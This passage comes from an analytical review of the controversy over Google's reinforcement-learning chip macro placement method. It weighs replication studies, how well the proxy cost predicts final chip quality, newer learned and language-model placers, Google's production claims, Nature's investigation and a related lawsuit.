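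Goldie and colleagues based their complaint that training stopped too early on training curves the team had posted for four of its six cases. In two of them, training was still improving when it stopped, and in the other two it had gone wrong partway and not recovered. Markov replies in his article that Google's instructions never asked for training to convergence, and that extra training improved some chip measures but worsened others. In the 2026 study, the team doubled the 200 iterations in Google's instructions to 400, kept the best floorplan from any point in the run, and restarted failed runs at least twice, with one exception. It chose the 400-iteration limit because of the cost, so some runs may not have finished learning.

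Technology matters because below about 10nm, factories print some layers in several passes, and wires become crowded at lower densities. Cheng and colleagues added versions of all three designs in ASAP7, an academic model of a 7nm technology rather than a real factory's process. They also converted Google's 7nm Ariane file into a format commercial tools can read, but the file has no timing information, so tests on it give only proxy cost and estimated wirelength. None of the circuits is a TPU block. The team kept the congestion and density weights at 0.5 for every technology, although Goldie and colleagues suggest adjusting them for older ones.

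The complaint about peer review no longer applies, because an IEEE journal accepted the 2026 study in December 2025 after two rounds of review. One reviewer and several outside researchers reproduced its annealing results, though the paper mentions no outside reproduction of its runs of Google's method.

Goldie and colleagues also say they asked Cheng and colleagues more than ten times for the 45nm netlists behind the 2023 results and never got them. Cheng and colleagues have published the data for the new study, apart from the 12nm factory files, which are proprietary. They cannot regenerate the clustered netlists from 2023, because hMETIS, the program that groups the cells, gives a different result each time it runs. They have since written a version that gives the same result every time.

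Goldie and colleagues also thought it unfair to compare a method from 2020 with commercial software released years later. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran the 2019 and 2020 versions of Cadence's placer on the 7nm Ariane, and both produced wires 13% shorter than Google's checkpoint did. In Google's blind study of 20 TPU blocks, its own method had done better than two commercial programs. Both results could be right, because Google's engineers used a system already trained on TPU blocks, while the San Diego team tested it on other kinds of circuit.

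Since 2021 Google has recommended a newer program, DREAMPlace, for placing the clusters of standard cells, but Cheng and colleagues kept the older force-directed method to test the claims of the 2021 paper. They ran some tests with DREAMPlace at a reviewer's request, but the reviewers later advised them to leave the results out of the journal article, so they put the results online.

### A stronger version of annealing

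The San Diego team also compared Google's method with a new, stronger annealing program, which runs 80 searches in parallel on one computer. A setting called the temperature controls how readily a search accepts a harmful change. At the starting temperature of 0.005, the usual rule accepts a change that raises the cost by 0.005 about 37% of the time. By the end, the temperature is so low that the program rejects almost all harmful changes.

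The program stops all 80 searches nine times during a run and copies the eight best layouts over the rest before the searches continue. This technique, called "go with the winners", dates from 1994. The new program used a quarter as many processors as the annealing in the 2023 study, and its proxy cost on the 45nm designs was 9% lower on average.

The comparison is a fair test of whether Google's method beats the best older techniques. It is weaker evidence about whether Google's researchers were careless in 2021, since they could not have compared their system with a program that did not exist yet. But every component of the new program was available to them, and the group inside Google had assembled most of it by early 2022.

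### Results on the nine test cases

Cheng and colleagues tested the methods on three designs in three technologies, nine cases in all. Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six cases, and Google's method had the lowest in the other three (the checkpoint twice and a policy trained from scratch once). Cadence's placer produced the shortest wires in eight cases and came within 2% of annealing in the ninth.

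The figures for BlackParrot at 45nm show how differently the methods can rank on different measures. For slack, numbers closer to zero are better.

| Method | Proxy cost | Wirelength (m) | Power (mW) | Worst slack (ps) | Total slack (ns) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's method, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | −205 | −1,203 | 19,068 |
| Google's checkpoint, fine-tuned | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | −230 | −1,487 | 21,507 |
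| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | −230 | −3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | −191 | −868 | 0.31 |
| Cadence's placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | −144 | −356 | 2.64 |
| Engineers | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4,470 | −97 | −322 | Not comparable |

Annealing had the lowest proxy cost, which both it and Google's method try to minimise, but the worst total negative slack in the table. The engineers had the highest proxy cost and the best timing. On the two larger designs, BlackParrot and MemPool, engineers beat Google's checkpoint on the final figures in five of six cases, spending less than 12 hours on each design. This bears directly on the 2021 paper's claim to match or beat human layouts. The results on Ariane were mixed. At 7nm and 12nm, the checkpoint's wires were 14% and 4% shorter than the engineers', but its total negative slack was worse.

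Google's method compared best with annealing on timing. Cheng and colleagues say the checkpoint had less total negative slack in six of the nine cases, but the count in their table reaches six only by taking the better of the checkpoint and the version trained from scratch each time. On Ariane at 12nm, the checkpoint did worse than annealing, while the version trained from scratch did better.

The results also varied by design. Annealing beat the checkpoint on proxy cost by 9 to 17% on BlackParrot and by smaller margins on Ariane. On MemPool, the largest design, Google's method had the lower proxy cost in all three technologies, by 1 to 7%, possibly because the team limited annealing to 12 hours per design. Within that limit, annealing ran only a quarter as many iterations on MemPool as on Ariane. Nobody has tested whether a longer search would match Google's method. Both the engineers and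 Cadence's placer still produced MemPool layouts with shorter wires and lower power than Google's method did in all three technologies.

The same table gives the clearest evidence so far on pre-training, and it partly supports Goldie and colleagues. On Ariane, starting from Google's checkpoint lowered proxy cost by less than 2% compared with training from scratch, at both 7nm and 12nm. On BlackParrot and MemPool, it lowered proxy cost by 8 to 15% and shortened the wires by 6 to 31% in the five cases where both versions finished. The 2023 study therefore handicapped Google's method on the larger designs by training from scratch. That doesn't explain the whole result, because annealing still beat the checkpoint on all three versions of BlackParrot.

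The team's own pre-training gave worse floorplans than Google's checkpoint in every technology. Following a recipe from the Google engineers' 2022 follow-up, the team made seven variants of Ariane by flipping the positions of the outer pins or shifting them along the edge, and trained on those before placing the original. A policy trained from scratch reached a good floorplan in about the same time as the pre-trained ones, whereas the follow-up had reported that starting from scratch took five times as long.

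The San Diego team checked its set-up on Google's own 7nm Ariane. Google had published a proxy cost of 0.787 for its best run, and the team got 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with the checkpoint, so the code was at least working as intended on that circuit. Annealing reached 0.750. The team then joined copies of Ariane into larger blocks, because Google says it has used the method on production blocks with more than 500 macros. On a block of four copies, with 532 macros, the checkpoint took 189 hours to reach 0.707, while annealing reached 0.693 in ten hours. Cadence's placer finished in about five minutes. Its proxy cost was far higher, at 0.992, but its estimated wirelength was 22% shorter than the checkpoint's.

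### What the runs cost

Cheng and colleagues count computing in the same way as Google's 2021 paper, with one GPU equal to ten ordinary processors. Fine-tuning the checkpoint on BlackParrot at 45nm used eight GPUs and 256 data-collection jobs for 64 hours:

(8 × 10 + 256) × 64.01 ≈ 21,500 processor-hours

Annealing used 80 processors for 11.2 hours, or 896 processor-hours, about a twenty-fourth of the figure for Google's method. Cadence's placer used eight processors for 20 minutes. The figure for Google's method is, if anything, low, because it counts data-collection jobs. Counting all 576 processor threads on the machines would nearly double it.

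With Google's 2021 settings, the same formula gives (16 × 10 + 512) × 6 = 4,032 processor-hours for a six-hour run on one block. The 2021 paper gives a lower total, 1,920, because it counts ten ordinary processors for each GPU instead of one for each data-collection job. By the San Diego formula, the team used about five times as many processor-hours on BlackParrot as Google did on a TPU block, so the objection about computing power is hard to sustain if it concerns the total. Goldie and colleagues could still argue that many machines running for a short time are not equivalent to fewer machines running for longer.

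Google's method costs more to run than annealing, but the difference is small by the standards of the industry. Cheng and colleagues put the cost of renting their machines on Google's cloud service at $33.06 an hour for Google's method and $3.21 for annealing. The BlackParrot run came to about $2,100 with Google's method and $36 with annealing. A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a tape-out would readily pay the difference for a better floorplan. A university group, or an architect who wants to compare hundreds of versions of a design, might choose between the methods on cost. Commercial placers need very little computing, but their users must buy a licence.

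### Runs that diverged

Google's method sometimes failed to converge. Cheng and colleagues ran it twice on Ariane at 12nm with the same machine, software, netlist and random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). One run converged to a good floorplan and the other diverged, meaning that its loss never came down. On MemPool at 7nm, one of the two versions of the method, trained from scratch or fine-tuned, never converged. Training from scratch also failed to converge on the four-copy Ariane, and the team gave up after three attempts. Google's pre-trained checkpoint and the team's own pre-trained policy both converged on that design.

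Pre-training also became unstable with more varied data. At 45nm, it converged with three or four variants of MemPool but diverged with five or seven. At 12nm, it diverged with every set. Google, by contrast, reported in 2021 that larger sets of training blocks gave better floorplans. The San Diego runs lasted only 50 iterations, and Cheng and colleagues do not know what causes the instability. It may come from the method, the released settings or some detail of Google's internal set-up that the public code lacks. Others who use the public code could have the same problem.

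Converged runs also vary, with large differences in timing. The team trained Google's method from scratch nine times on Ariane at 7nm, using three seeds three times each, and ran annealing with ten seeds.

| Measure | Google's method, nine runs | Annealing, ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy cost, mean (standard deviation) | 0.949 (0.010) | 0.926 (0.010) |
| Wirelength in metres, mean | 1.008 | 0.898 |
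| Wirelength in metres, range | 0.985 to 1.027 | 0.887 to 0.905 |
| Total slack in nanoseconds, mean | −160 | −94 |
| Total slack in nanoseconds, range | −60 to −355 | −37 to −141 |

The difference in wirelength is reliable, because annealing's longest wirelength is 8% shorter than the shortest from Google's method. Total slack is far less reliable. Three runs of Google's method with the same seed gave total slacks of −164, −228 and −355 nanoseconds. Annealing always gives the same result for a given seed, but its total slack varied almost fourfold between seeds.

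Most of the nine-case comparison has only one run per method, so a second run could have reversed many of its timing results, whether Google's method won or lost. The 2021 paper's table has the same weakness because it gives a single result for each TPU block. Cheng and colleagues describe the advantage of annealing and of human layouts over Google's latest version as statistically significant, but their repeated runs cover one design in one technology, and all start from an untrained policy. They have not published repeated runs of the checkpoint, the version that Goldie and colleagues would consider the fairer test.

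Google does not appear to have answered the 2026 study. Reporters at Communications of the ACM, the magazine that published Markov's journal article, asked Google and DeepMind for AlphaChip benchmark results, and the companies did not provide any.

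## How well the floorplanning reward predicts the finished chip

Simulated annealing and Google's method both try to lower the proxy cost, so comparing their proxy costs shows which one lowers it further, but not whether a lower cost means a better chip. Testing that requires running many floorplans of one circuit through place and route and checking whether their ranking by proxy cost matches their ranking by final results. Cheng and colleagues included such a test in their 2026 study, but its final results are again software estimates, not measurements of chips.

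### Rank correlations on one design

The team collected 30 floorplans of the 7nm version of Ariane, all produced by Google's method trained from scratch and all with a proxy cost below 1.0. After place and route, it compared the proxy cost with each final measure using Kendall's rank correlation, which depends only on order. Two floorplans count as an agreeing pair if the one with the lower proxy cost also has the better final result, and as a disagreeing pair if it has the worse one. The correlation is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total of 435 pairs. It is 1 if the two orders match completely, near 0 if about half the pairs agree, and −1 if the orders are reversed.

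| Final measure | Correlation with proxy cost | Share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.32 | 66% |
| Total slack | 0.09 | 54% |
| Area | 0.06 | 53% |
| Worst slack | 0.05 | 53% |

With 30 floorplans, two unrelated measures would often show a correlation of about 0.13 in either direction by chance. The correlations for wirelength and power are clearly above that level, but those for slack and area are too small to distinguish from zero. In the team's earlier test, on a 45nm version of Ariane, the correlation was weaker for wirelength and stronger for worst slack, so the correlations also depend on the technology.

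The test also bears on Goldie's argument that adding several rough measures cancels some of their errors. The full proxy cost predicted routed wirelength slightly better (0.40) than its best single term, estimated wirelength (0.36). The gain was smaller for power, 0.32 against 0.30. For total slack, the congestion term alone did better than the full cost, 0.15 against 0.09, though a gap that small could be chance.

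The correlation is weak partly because the team tested only good floorplans. Suppose a score and a result have a linear correlation of 0.8 across all legal floorplans. If we keep only the floorplans with low scores, so that the scores vary a third as much, the correlation falls to about 0.4, because the score's errors are as large as before and account for more of the remaining variation. The team's figures are therefore little evidence of whether the proxy cost can reject a terrible floorplan, though it probably can. But a policy near the end of its training chooses among fairly good floorplans, so the lower correlation applies to it.

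The study's repeated runs on Ariane suggest a closer link between proxy cost and timing. Nine complete runs of Google's method ended with proxy costs between 0.934 and 0.965. In 31 of the 36 possible pairs, the run with the lower cost also had the better total slack, which gives a correlation of 0.72. For the ten annealing runs, the correlation was 0.29. Both samples are small, so the strength of the link remains uncertain.

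### BlackParrot ranked two ways

The proxy cost is a much worse predictor when the layouts being compared come from different methods. The six layouts of BlackParrot at 45nm show this most clearly.

| Method | Proxy cost | Rank by proxy cost | Total slack (ns) | Rank by total slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 1 | −3,013 | 6 |
| Google's checkpoint, fine-tuned | 0.970 | 2 | −1,487 | 5 |
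| Cadence's placer | 1.024 | 3 | −356 | 2 |
| Google's method, from scratch | 1.057 | 4 | −1,203 | 4 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 5 | −868 | 3 |
| Engineers | 1.263 | 6 | −322 | 1 |

The two rankings disagree on 13 of the 15 pairs, a Kendall rank correlation of −0.73. The engineers' layout had the worst proxy cost.

The terms of the formula show where the engineers lost. Their layout and the annealed one have the same wirelength term, 0.054, although the engineers' routed wires were 10% shorter. The whole gap of 0.385 in proxy cost comes from the two crowding terms:

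0.5 × (1.158 − 0.711) + 0.5 × (1.260 − 0.936) = 0.224 + 0.162 ≈ 0.385

Density accounts for the first part and congestion for the second. But the routing software finished the engineers' layout without breaking any design rules, so the formula penalised the layout for crowding that did no visible harm. Engineers often pack macros along the edges of the canvas to leave one large open area for the standard cells. That would fill some grid squares completely and raise the density term, which may explain much of the penalty.

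BlackParrot at 45nm is the extreme case. On the 7nm version, annealing again had the lowest proxy cost, but its total slack of −425 nanoseconds was third best of six and much better than the checkpoint's −1,449. Still, the layout with the lowest proxy cost did not have the best total slack in any of the study's nine test cases. The engineers' layouts had the highest proxy cost in seven cases and the best total slack in six, counting one tie.

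### What choosing by the proxy cost gains

If a team makes 30 floorplans and sends only the one with the lowest proxy cost through place and route, a simple model gives the expected benefit over picking a floorplan at random. The model assumes that the proxy cost and the final result both follow bell curves and that one rises linearly with the other, apart from random error.

The best of 30 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.04 standard deviations above the mean. A team that could choose by the final result itself would gain all of that. A team that chooses by a proxy gains 2.04 times the linear correlation between the proxy and the result. For bell curves, a Kendall correlation of τ corresponds to a linear correlation of sin(πτ/2), so the gains are:

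wirelength: 2.04 × sin(π × 0.402 / 2) = 2.04 × 0.59 ≈ 1.2 standard deviations

total slack: 2.04 × sin(π × 0.090 / 2) = 2.04 × 0.14 ≈ 0.3 standard deviations

A team could instead ignore the proxy cost, run place and route on a few random floorplans and keep the best. The last column below shows how many random floorplans it would need to match the proxy's gain.

| Measure | Linear correlation | Gain from the best of 30 by proxy cost | Random floorplans to route for the same gain |
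|---|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.59 | 1.2 | 5 or 6 |
| Power | 0.48 | 1.0 | About 4 |
| Total slack | 0.14 | 0.3 | Fewer than 2 |
| Worst slack | 0.08 | 0.2 | Fewer than 2 |

The proxy cost is useful for finding floorplans with short wires, since it takes milliseconds to compute and saves four or five slow runs. But routing two random floorplans and keeping the better one gives better total slack than choosing from 30 by proxy cost.

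Across nine repeated runs on Ariane, the standard deviation was about 1.5% for wirelength and 88 nanoseconds for total slack. With that much variation, choosing by proxy cost would shorten the wires by a little under 2% and recover about 25 of the average 160 nanoseconds of total slack.

These figures are rough. In the model, a positive correlation means that lower cost goes with better slack. Slack doesn't closely follow a bell curve, since a perfect choice among 30 would gain 179 nanoseconds in the model, more than there are to recover. If the nine-run correlation of 0.72 is closer to the true value than 0.09, the gain in total slack rises from 0.3 to about 1.9 standard deviations. The model also covers only a choice from an existing pool, not a search that pushes the score far below anything in the pool, where the relation may break down or reverse, as it did on BlackParrot.

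The proxy cost's weakness on timing matters because the choice of floorplan mainly affects timing. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* reports how much the final results varied between floorplans of the same circuit, on 16 tasks with five candidates each. The standard deviation averaged 80% of the mean for total slack, 1.6% for power and 0.3% for area. The proxy cost is a fair guide to power, which barely changes from one floorplan to the next, but on the best direct test it was a very poor guide to total slack.

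### A weak search or a wrong target

A system can produce a poor floorplan because its search fails to find low-cost layouts or because its cost formula gives low costs to poor layouts. More computing power or a better search algorithm can fix the first problem, but the second requires a different formula.

Google's method seems to have both problems. Annealing reached a lower proxy cost in six of the nine cases with far less computing, so the method's search was often not the best available. But a better search would not have fixed the timing, which the proxy cost doesn't track. On BlackParrot at 45nm, annealing cut the proxy cost by 9% compared with Google's checkpoint and shortened the wires by 13%, while total slack got about twice as bad.

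Cheng and colleagues conclude that this proxy is not a sound optimisation target. That is fair for timing, though the evidence comes from one correlation test and nine comparisons across three designs. The conclusion is too strong for wirelength, because a correlation of 0.59 makes the proxy useful as a first filter if slower tools make the final choice.

### Judging placers by the routed layout

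Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, ran six placement programs on 20 circuits and took every result through an open-source design flow to measure final power, performance and area. The six included annealing, two programs that follow the gradient of a smooth cost formula, and two that use reinforcement learning. The intermediate measures correlated only weakly with the final ones, and some programs that did best on the intermediate measures gave unsatisfactory final results.

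The benchmark made such tests possible for academics. The older contest circuits that most researchers used come in a simplified format without the technology files that later design steps need, so nobody could route them properly. The new benchmark's main weakness is that 12 of its 20 circuits contain no macros. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* also reports that the benchmark's floorplans are only about 30% full, compared with 60 to 70% in practice, which makes routing unrealistically easy.

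Cheng and colleagues note that most of the reinforcement learning placers that followed Google's still have results only on the old contest circuits, with no post-routing measurements. *CARVE* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for companies to reuse trained placement policies without sharing their circuits. Its system accepts a newly adapted policy if the policy lowers the median estimated wirelength by at least 5% over 30 paired trials and passes a statistical test. Given the correlations above, a policy that passes will probably give shorter wires, but it might not give a faster chip.

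### Learning the score from expert layouts

Another repair is to replace the formula with a learned reward. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) blame the reward for most of the gap between learned and expert layouts. They argue that much of what engineers know, such as how to avoid awkward notches between macros, is too hard to write as a formula. So they trained a reward model, a network that scores each placement step, on finished layouts.

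They started from 50 layouts of one design, made with an expert's help. A finished layout doesn't record the order in which the engineer placed the macros, so they assumed a fixed order and split each layout into steps. One version of their model learned by comparing the expert's position for each macro with a random legal position, and training raised the score of the expert's choice. The other version used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make the expert's whole sequence of moves the best one.

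Chen and colleagues measured how often the models scored the expert's position higher than every alternative in a random set. The comparison version was right almost every time on the two designs it trained on, and did well on a close relative of one of them. Its accuracy fell sharply on a very different design, where the inverse version did much better. The inverse version also produced better routing and timing on Ariane, although it agreed with the expert less often. Agreement with an expert is itself a proxy, and here it was misleading in the same way as the proxy cost. Random alternatives may be part of the reason, since a model can learn to reject clearly bad positions without learning to choose between two sensible ones.

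On circuits that neither model had seen, the inverse version cut routed wirelength by an average of 5.4% compared with MaskPlace, an earlier reinforcement learning placer that learns from estimated wirelength. It also reduced overflow, the demand for wires beyond the available space, by more than 70%. On timing, total slack and the number of late paths improved, but the model ranked lower on worst slack. These results come from a commercial tool's early estimate of the routing, while the figures for Ariane come from a complete run. Although the model can only be as good as the engineers it copies, the results are still encouraging given that it learned from 50 layouts of a single design.

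### Giving the slow tools better candidates

If the proxy cost can't identify the best floorplan, a team can use it to pick a shortlist, then run place and route on each floorplan and choose the best result. The shortlist is only useful if its floorplans differ. The best-of-30 calculation assumes they are independent, but a search that keeps improving one layout produces near-copies.

*DiversePlace* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the five best layouts that EfficientPlace, a strong reinforcement learning placer from 2024, produced for a contest circuit called adaptec1. For the macros that EfficientPlace's policy placed, the average distance between two layouts was 0.01 of a macro's diagonal, so the five were practically the same. The paper's own system gives its policy a bonus for layouts that differ from the good ones it has already found, but only if their estimated wirelength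 is within 5% of the best. This raised the average distance to 1.87 diagonals, with slightly lower wirelength.

Zhou and colleagues then routed 60 layouts from each system on a version of Ariane. Of these, 59 of DiversePlace's layouts and 52 of EfficientPlace's completed the flow. They counted a layout as good if it was at least as fast as EfficientPlace's median and had wires no longer than its median. By that standard, 35% of DiversePlace's layouts were good, compared with 18% of EfficientPlace's. Routing 20 layouts and keeping the fastest gave an average clock speed of 184.2 MHz, only 0.8% higher than the 182.7 MHz from taking the layout with the lowest estimated wirelength.

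Zhou and colleagues say they left a better measure out of the reward because it takes too long to compute. Positioning the standard cells and estimating congestion takes nearly three minutes per layout on the smallest contest circuit and almost two hours on the largest. Doing this for the 10,000 layouts in one training run would take about 20 days even on the smallest circuit.

### Language models as placers

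Some newer systems use general-purpose AI models that read text and images and need no training on chips. The two main examples use different feedback.

*See it to Place it* describes VeoPlace, which shows a Gemini model pictures of earlier layouts with their scores and has it suggest regions for the largest macros. DREAMPlace, a gradient-based placer, then pulls the macros towards the suggested regions while it arranges everything else. Each run makes 2,000 layouts and calls the model 125 times, at a cost of about $7. VeoPlace scores layouts only by estimated wirelength, which was 0.5 to 4.4% lower than with DREAMPlace alone on all eight contest circuits. The model does contribute to the results, since replacing its suggestions with random regions gave worse ones even with twice as many layouts.

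After full routing, these gains carried over to wirelength but to little else. VeoPlace's wires were 1 to 3% shorter than DREAMPlace's on three of four test designs and about 1% longer on the fourth. Power differed by less than 1% on all four. Total slack improved by 15% on one design, and two others had little or no lateness with either system. On the remaining design, the worst path missed its deadline by about 150 nanoseconds with every method, so the clock target was far out of reach and the timing comparison means little.

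*PlaceReasoner-Beta* uses feedback from the slow tools. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main tests, proposes five floorplans. A checking program looks for overlaps and badly oriented macros, and the model revises its proposals. Floorplans that pass go through standard-cell placement, which gives early estimates of timing and crowding, and the most promising go through complete routing. At each stage the model receives a diagnosis and changes the layout. Running the slow tools is practical because the system tests a handful of candidates instead of thousands. The system also has written rules from expert practice, such as placing macros around the edges with their pins facing the logic they connect to.

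The test set has eight open-source designs, each in a square and an elongated shape. On the square versions, the system had the best timing of all methods whose layouts broke no design rules, and its total slack was on average 58% closer to zero than the best competitor's. It led on six of the eight elongated versions. DREAMPlace, which minimises estimated wirelength directly, produced routed wires 37 to 97% longer on the five square designs it completed, and tens of thousands of rule violations.

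That comparison probably flatters the new system, because it used version 4.0 of DREAMPlace with its published settings. *See it to Place it* reproduces published figures for version 4.0 on the eight contest circuits, where that version's estimated wirelength is 2.1 to 4.2 times that of version 4.3.0. The designs are also modest, with at most 132 macros in a 45nm technology. The paper's ablations remove either the images or the expert rules, but never the routing feedback, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from optimising for routing results. Routing was still essential for choosing the best floorplan, because only 68 of the 80 that the system proposed across the 16 tasks completed routing, and only 42 did so without breaking a design rule.

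## What production use and journal reviews showed about Google's claims

The outside tests used circuits that Google does not make, so they can't show how well its method lays out TPUs. Google's main evidence on that question is that it has built chips with the method's layouts. Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reports that Goldie and Mirhoseini argued in March 2023 that manufacturing chips below 10nm validates a method far more strongly than almost any paper does.

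### The chips Google has built

Goldie and colleagues give dates and counts for four chips.

| Date | Chip | Layouts from Google's method |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | TPU v5e | 10 |
| September 2021 | TPU v5p | 15 |
| October 2022 | Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU | 25 |
| March 2024 | Axion, a general-purpose data-centre processor | 7 |

The TPU dates are tape-out dates, and the Axion date is when Google adopted the layouts. Goldie and colleagues say the method produced a larger share of blocks and beat human experts by a wider margin with each TPU generation. They also mention other hardware at Alphabet, Google's parent company, that they can't yet name.

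Google DeepMind measures that margin as the average reduction in wirelength for each TPU generation, compared with its own design team's placements. Google has not published how the method's layouts compare with its engineers' on timing or power for any of these chips. Its only comparison of timing and power covers the five blocks in the 2021 paper. Markov notes in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* that those blocks came from a TPU that Google had already manufactured.

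MediaTek, a large chip designer, is the only outside company that Google names as a user. In September 2024 a senior vice-president there announced that the company had extended the method for its most advanced chips. MediaTek says it combined the method with the industry's best practices but gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of any improvement came from Google's method. The announcement does show that another chip company found the method worth building on.

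### What a working chip proves

A working chip shows that its layouts were good enough to meet the manufacturer's rules and let signals arrive on time, at least after later software had repaired them. Most academic placement programs have never passed that test, so Goldie and Mirhoseini have a point. But Google manufactures only one layout of each block, so the chip can't show whether the engineers, simulated annealing or a commercial program would have produced a better one.

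Counting the adopted layouts doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose engineers and a program each lay out 40 blocks and are equally good on average. On any one block, the difference in wirelength between the two layouts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. If the company always builds the layout with shorter wires, it will use the program's layout on about 20 blocks, and on those blocks the program's wires will be shorter by an average of

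0.8 × 5% = 4%

The company could truthfully report 20 adopted layouts with a 4% advantage, even though the program is no better than its engineers. The program would still be useful, since wires across all 40 blocks would be 2% shorter than with the engineers alone. Google does not specify whether its published averages cover every block or only those where it used the method. Such selection is a weaker explanation for the growing share of blocks, which suggests that the method improved relative to the engineers, that the engineers came to trust it more, or both.

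Markov offers a less flattering explanation, "dogfooding", which means using one's own product even when it is inferior. He argues that most chips have blocks that don't limit the chip's speed, and that Google could have used weaker layouts there with little harm to the chip. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project and matter far more to Google than a research paper. They say the TPU team took a long time to trust the method's layouts, even after these were beating human ones on the metrics. Markov has no direct evidence for his explanation, but Google hasn't said which blocks it chose or by what rule, so its reply is also unverified.

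### The comparison that would show it

A test of whether Google's system is superior would give every method the same netlist, canvas and timing targets. Engineers, Google's system, annealing and a commercial program would each lay out every block, with the same deadline and operators who know their tools. The same software would then place the cells, route the wires and repair the timing. Judges who didn't know which method made which layout would rank the results, and the report would cover every block, including those where a tool failed.

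In Google's blind study of 20 TPU blocks in May 2020, its method produced the best layout most often, followed by human experts and then the commercial programs. Google's method beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and the other 15 to 1. If two methods were equally good, results at least this lopsided would occur about 5% of the time for the first comparison and about 0.05% of the time for the second. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the results, and the remaining doubt is whether Google set up the commercial programs properly.

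Satrajit Chatterjee, a former Google engineering manager, disputes Google's comparison of its method with commercial software. *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023) describes slides that his team circulated inside Google in the summer of 2020. According to the complaint, Google's researchers ran two commercial programs with default settings and without the vendors' help, but adjusted their own method for each design. Chatterjee also alleges that more than a third of the runs of Cadence's placer failed to finish and that the researchers counted those as wins for their method. He says his team's corrected experiments gave mixed results.

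These are allegations in a lawsuit, and they may not concern the same experiments as the blind study. The complaint also quotes a September 2020 email in which Chatterjee's manager wrote that the two commercial programs together had placed first almost as often as Google's method. That is compatible with Google's account, since a method can win more often than any single rival without winning most of the time. Google has not described a similar blind study for the later TPUs.

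### Nature's investigation

Andrew Kahng of the San Diego team says in *For the Record* (Kahng, 2023) that he was Reviewer #3 of the *Nature* paper from November 2020. When the journal published it in June 2021, he wrote the accompanying commentary, in which he said the results could seem magical to experienced chip designers. He expected the industry to try to replicate the results.

The paper listed its code as available on reasonable request. Markov, citing the published peer reviews, says *Nature* had accepted the paper on condition that Google release its code and data. Google put the code online in January 2022. Goldie and colleagues say the release continued until July because Google had to check export rules and remove links to internal software, and that a second Google team replicated the paper's results during that time. Cheng and colleagues say that neither the code nor the data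 was fully available as of November 2025. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the method, because the learning code is public but the TPU blocks and the source code of two supporting programs are not.

Pressure on *Nature* grew when Kahng presented the first San Diego study in March 2023. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Communications of the ACM (2023) that the journal should either explain its decision to publish or retract the paper. Kahng declined to take a position and said the choice belonged to the journal and the authors.

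On 20 September 2023, *Nature* added an editor's note warning readers that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims and that the journal was investigating. The next day it retracted Kahng's commentary, but not the paper itself. Retraction Watch reports that Kahng had changed his assessment of the work. According to the retraction notice, he did so because of new information about the paper's methods.

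The investigation ended in Google's favour. Goldie and colleagues quote an April 2024 letter from a senior *Nature* editor, who chose an addendum over a correction because "there is little that actually needs correcting". The journal published the addendum and removed the note in September 2024. It has announced no change to the paper since.

Goldie and colleagues treat this outcome as vindication, while Markov says the addendum answered none of the main concerns. The letter is good evidence that *Nature* did not find serious misreporting. It is weaker evidence on whether the method beats other tools, because *Nature* published no new comparison with them and removed the note without a public explanation. The addendum's only new experiment tested how the cells' starting positions affected results on one TPU block. A reader commenting on Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* objected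 that this block is only about 24% full, so even a careless floorplan might do well on it.

### The lawsuit and the ACM's inquiry

In February 2022, Google's internal committee declined to publish "Stronger Baselines", the critical manuscript from inside the company. Google fired Chatterjee the next month, and he sued on 6 May 2022, claiming it had punished him for reporting what he believed was fraud. Google's side cites a sworn declaration by a Google investigator, who says Chatterjee suspected fraud but acknowledged having no evidence of it. Chatterjee answers that he based his suspicion on the test results, the slides and the emails.

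On 19 July 2023 Judge Frederick Chung tentatively ruled against dismissing the claims. He held that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim of retaliation for refusing to take part in an unlawful act, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). This is the last widely reported step, and press coverage does not make clear whether the case has since ended.

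The case is unlikely to settle the technical dispute, because a whistleblower claim depends on what the employee reasonably believed and why the employer fired him. Chatterjee could win or lose whether or not the *Nature* paper overstates its claims. Some of the messages he quotes also support a milder reading than fraud. In one, a Google vice-president wrote of seeing no cheating, only researchers who were excited about early results and perhaps hyped them.

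Markov's article has also come under review. By 2026 its publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), had attached an expression of concern, which states that the ACM is investigating the article's content and the transparency of its disclosures but makes no finding. In December 2024 the ACM's editor-in-chief had also invited Dean and his coauthors on the *Nature* paper to submit their technical reply for peer review.

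### Who gains from each answer

Google sells computing on TPUs through its cloud business, and a reputation for leading chip design helps it do so. Chatterjee alleges a more specific motive. He says that in 2020 Google was negotiating a cloud contract worth about $120 million with a design-software company, called "Company S" in the complaint. He feared that the company would sign partly because it believed Google had overtaken its products. According to the complaint, Company S had also supported the tests with licences and training.

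The method's two lead authors, Goldie and Mirhoseini, have a business interest of their own. They left Google in August 2022, were back at Google DeepMind by 2024, and later founded Ricursive, which develops AI for chip design. Their reputation in that market depends partly on this work.

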